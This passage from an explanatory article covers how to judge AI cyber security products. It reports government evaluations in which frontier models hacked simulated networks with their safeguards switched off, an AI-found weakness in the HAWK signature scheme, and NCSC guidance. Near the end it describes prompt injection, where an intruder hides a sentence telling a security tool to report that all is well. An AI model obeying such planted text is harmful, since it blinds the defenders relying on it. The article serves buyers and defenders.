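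The third mistake is testing only in the laboratory, on data from the same source and period as the training data. Attackers change their programs to get past detection, so a tool that did well in January may do badly by June. The answers treated as correct can also change. Rhode cites research on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. It found that some of those products later changed their verdict on the same file.

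Arp and colleagues reviewed academic papers, not commercial products, and their review predates most of the language models now in security software. Companies may test more carefully than academics do, because their customers will eventually face real attacks. But companies also have more reason to choose a test that flatters their products, and customers can't tell how a company tested its product unless it publishes the method.

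Rhode compares a single performance score to an exam result. A mark of 95% doesn't show whether the student is better at algebra or geometry, or how hard the exam was. People often compare AI models by their scores on different tests, though nobody would rank two students who had sat different exams. Public collections of malicious files can make a test too easy, because slower methods may already have identified everything in them.

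The guide therefore suggests tests that buyers can run without seeing inside the product. They can collect and label recent attacks from their own network, so that the tool can't succeed merely by recognising old ones. They can stop a copy of the product from updating and watch how quickly its performance falls. They can also disguise a malicious program that the product already catches, or slow an attack down, and see whether the product still raises an alarm. For a tool that looks for anomalies, Rhode recommends creating some harmless ones to see whether the tool ranks the dangerous ones above them. These tests measure the whole product, including any written rules and human analysts behind it, so they can't show that the AI is responsible for the results, though a buyer who only wants fewer break-ins doesn't need to know that.

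Buyers who can't do all this should ask the vendor for the rates of missed attacks and false alarms, and for details of the test data, including the digital fingerprints of the malicious files. Customers could use the fingerprints to check whether threats advertised as "unknown" had been on public lists for years.

Few small companies have the staff for such tests, but they may not need the product either. Wenham thought an AI-enabled monitoring system would probably be too expensive for a company with a simple network, and would add little or nothing to good basic security. She thought a large enterprise might well justify the cost, but told buyers to "beware the snake oil salesman" and evaluate the products in detail. In 2026, the NCSC was still asking organisations that wanted to find software flaws with AI whether it was the best way to improve security, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s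 NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

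## Does the scepticism still hold now that AI can find serious vulnerabilities?

A sceptic about AI security products may believe that AI does little for attackers or defenders, or may think that it can do a great deal but that anyone selling it should produce evidence. Levy asked for evidence about every security product. Chichester's 2019 remark that attackers didn't need AI to break in was closer to the first view, which events in 2026 have shown to be wrong.

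### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the most capable general AI models available at a given time. It gives each model a set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and rates each task by how long a human expert would need. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it can complete 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the institute reported a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic.

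In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and the test was becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though the institute had limited how much text a model could process.

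For harder tests, the institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for a model to attack. In one called The Last Ones, the model starts inside a small, weakly defended network and has to complete 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and a later version finished it in six of ten attempts.

The newest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. The AI Security Institute designed it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours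 and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). All 12 attempts were on the same network, so the results show how reliably the model can hack that network, but not what share of real companies it could hack.

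Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was hardly better at evading detection, scoring 52% against the older model's 51%, which is a reason to keep looking for intruders. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

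### A claim that outsiders could check

In July 2026, Anthropic made a claim about its own product that came close to what Levy had asked of vendors. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard after surviving two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher working with the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised it on managing the project.

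HAWK starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and disguises it. An attacker has to work out how the disguised lattice matches the original. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry would make this easier, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found that way. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

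Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published code with its announcement on 28 July, so anyone can check whether it recovers the key. The attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided for such attempts, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK from the standardisation process because of the attack, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

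They were impressed, but they didn't think the model had done all the work. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believed only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later that week. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can quickly finish what experts have started than that it can do what they can't, though the difference may not matter much to someone relying on a flawed signature.

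Anthropic's other main result was much harder to check. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack still needs far too much computing for anyone to run it. The model found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are even better at producing results that look real but are misleading than at producing real ones.

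Buyers of AI security tools usually face something more like the AES problem, because they can't check a claim such as "detects unknown threats" by running an attack and seeing whether it recovers a key. Like Darktrace's success against APT41, the HAWK attack doesn't show how much the same tool would miss elsewhere.

### How the NCSC's view changed

In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and attacks more frequent. It expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would shorten it further.

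But the NCSC thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, which means a probability of roughly 25% to 35% on the British government's scale. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy simulation without human help. A simulation isn't a real attack, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold. The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), includes projections to 2028.

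At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, Chichester also said he had become less sceptical over the past year about AI's importance for cyber security, according to Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026). He acknowledged that his audience had heard the NCSC say "now is the time to act" before, and added, "I mean it this time." Witts (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* that Chichester gave the example of government officials using AI to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find.

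The NCSC's account of how attackers break in has changed less. In November, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the attackers' AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own) used tools with capabilities already available to a typical attacker. The attackers Levy called "toerags" can now attempt many more attacks, but they haven't become experts. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, told Grant Powell of BCS that attackers were using AI to move faster, and that she had not yet seen a material change in their sophistication. Defenders had quickly stopped some attacks that they believed AI had written, because the people behind them lacked expertise.

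Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, had drawn a similar distinction in June 2025. He didn't think AI offered "any magic new tools", but he said it made it much easier to do something disruptive, according to Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025). On the whole, he expected scanning for flaws to help defenders, who fix what they find, more than attackers, who exploit it.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was gloomier in September 2026. He warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers, Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One reason is that an attacker loses little if their agent crashes a hospital's server, while a defender's agent that does so has caused the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

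The NCSC nevertheless plans to rely heavily on such agents. Under its Cyber Shield plan, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would detect and respond to attacks. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, set out the idea in May 2026. Computer Weekly quoted her as saying it would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine-speed cyber defence", wording that resembles vendor marketing. She wanted the system working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In July, the NCSC asked companies and universities to help build it, as The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* reported.

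The NCSC's "Cyber Shield" plan depends on reliable and explainable AI that organisations can use with confidence in live systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. That the NCSC lists this as a requirement suggests it cannot yet buy such AI.

Michael Jepson, head of penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, welcomed the ambition but thought organisations should concentrate on basics such as passwords and monitoring. In teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*, he said that many break-ins come from failures of process or configuration that an AI agent wouldn't flag. The NCSC's November report supports his view that the basics matter. But if attackers' agents can exploit familiar weaknesses, defenders' agents should be able to find at least some of them first.

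### New questions for buyers

The NCSC remained cautious about AI tools even as it became more worried about AI attacks. In 2026, it published questions for organisations that want to use AI to find software vulnerabilities. According to Digital Watch, the NCSC warned that finding more vulnerabilities could make security worse without a process for sorting and fixing them. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received an official identifier in 2025, while a US government catalogue listed about 400 as newly exploited. Attackers exploited only about 40 of those before a fix existed.

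Counting vulnerabilities creates another base-rate problem. If a tool finds 1,000 typical vulnerabilities, attackers may only ever use ten of them, so a vendor who advertises the total is describing the tool's activity rather than its effect on security. The proportion that attackers use may rise as AI makes it easier to exploit flaws they used to ignore. For now, the NCSC recommends prioritising exploitable flaws, starting with systems that outsiders can reach, and having both people and AI check the results.

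The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published much longer guidance in May, including two lists of questions for vendors. It warns buyers not to treat a vendor's word, a demonstration or a small trial as proof that a tool will work well in a real environment. It tells buyers to ask what the AI measurably improves, such as the time taken to detect an attack or the rates of missed attacks and false alarms, and to request figures from operational use. They should also ask which features work today, which are still planned, and whether the AI does better than existing methods that don't use it.

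Much of this repeats the NCSC's 2019 advice to start with a problem, check what data the tool needs, keep skilled people and have a fallback. The question about missed attacks and false alarms is an important addition to the checklist CMS drew from that advice. It also puts more of the burden of proof on vendors, as Levy wanted.

Security tools increasingly contain language models, which raises new questions for buyers. These models can follow text they are processing as if it were an instruction, so an intruder might hide a sentence in a document telling the tool to report that everything is fine. The Australian centre tells buyers to ask how the vendor protects against such manipulation, and whether they could reconstruct the AI's inputs and decisions after an incident. It also advises them to let the AI act unsupervised only when the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance.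 The NCSC's list covers the permissions a model receives, how long its provider keeps the data and which country's laws apply.

The Australian lists are still easy on vendors in places. The centre advises buyers to look for "explanations of generalisation" to find out how a tool handles an attack it has never seen, but a vendor with a bad product can still explain generalisation well. Testing the tool on attacks that appeared after the vendor froze the software would be more useful. The centre also illustrates AI detection with an imaginary organisation whose tool keeps getting more accurate, but gives no figures for the improvement.

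### How long to wait for evidence

Caution about AI tools now slows defenders down. The test of the imaginary email filter took about two months from freezing the software to labelling the last messages. In that time, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about a third, at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. The vendor may also have replaced the tested version by then. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, by Alexander Martin (2026), reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The project maintains the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers. A company that spends a year choosing a tool to help it keep up with patches will fall a long way behind.

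How long a buyer should wait depends on what the tool does. If it finds vulnerabilities, a company can check each finding by trying to reproduce it on a test copy of its system. The British government ran trials of this sort in weekly hackathons, where teams used frontier AI to scan its public code. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* gives as the reason that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. A small trial can start within days, and a company can act on each confirmed flaw without knowing how many others the tool missed. But a buyer of a tool that detects intruders still needs the slower test, because catching one intruder doesn't show the tool's error rates.

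Real capability also makes unsupported claims easier to sell. In 2017, a salesperson had to exaggerate to make hackers sound unstoppable, but now they can accurately describe a government test in which an AI model broke into a well-defended network for $50, then offer a product that has never faced such an attack. A label such as "built on OpenAI's models" doesn't help buyers much. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are both OpenAI models, but only the newer one could get through Zero Energy, and only with its safeguards off. Buyers need to know which model is in the product, how the vendor has configured it, and which attacks it has stopped in that configuration.
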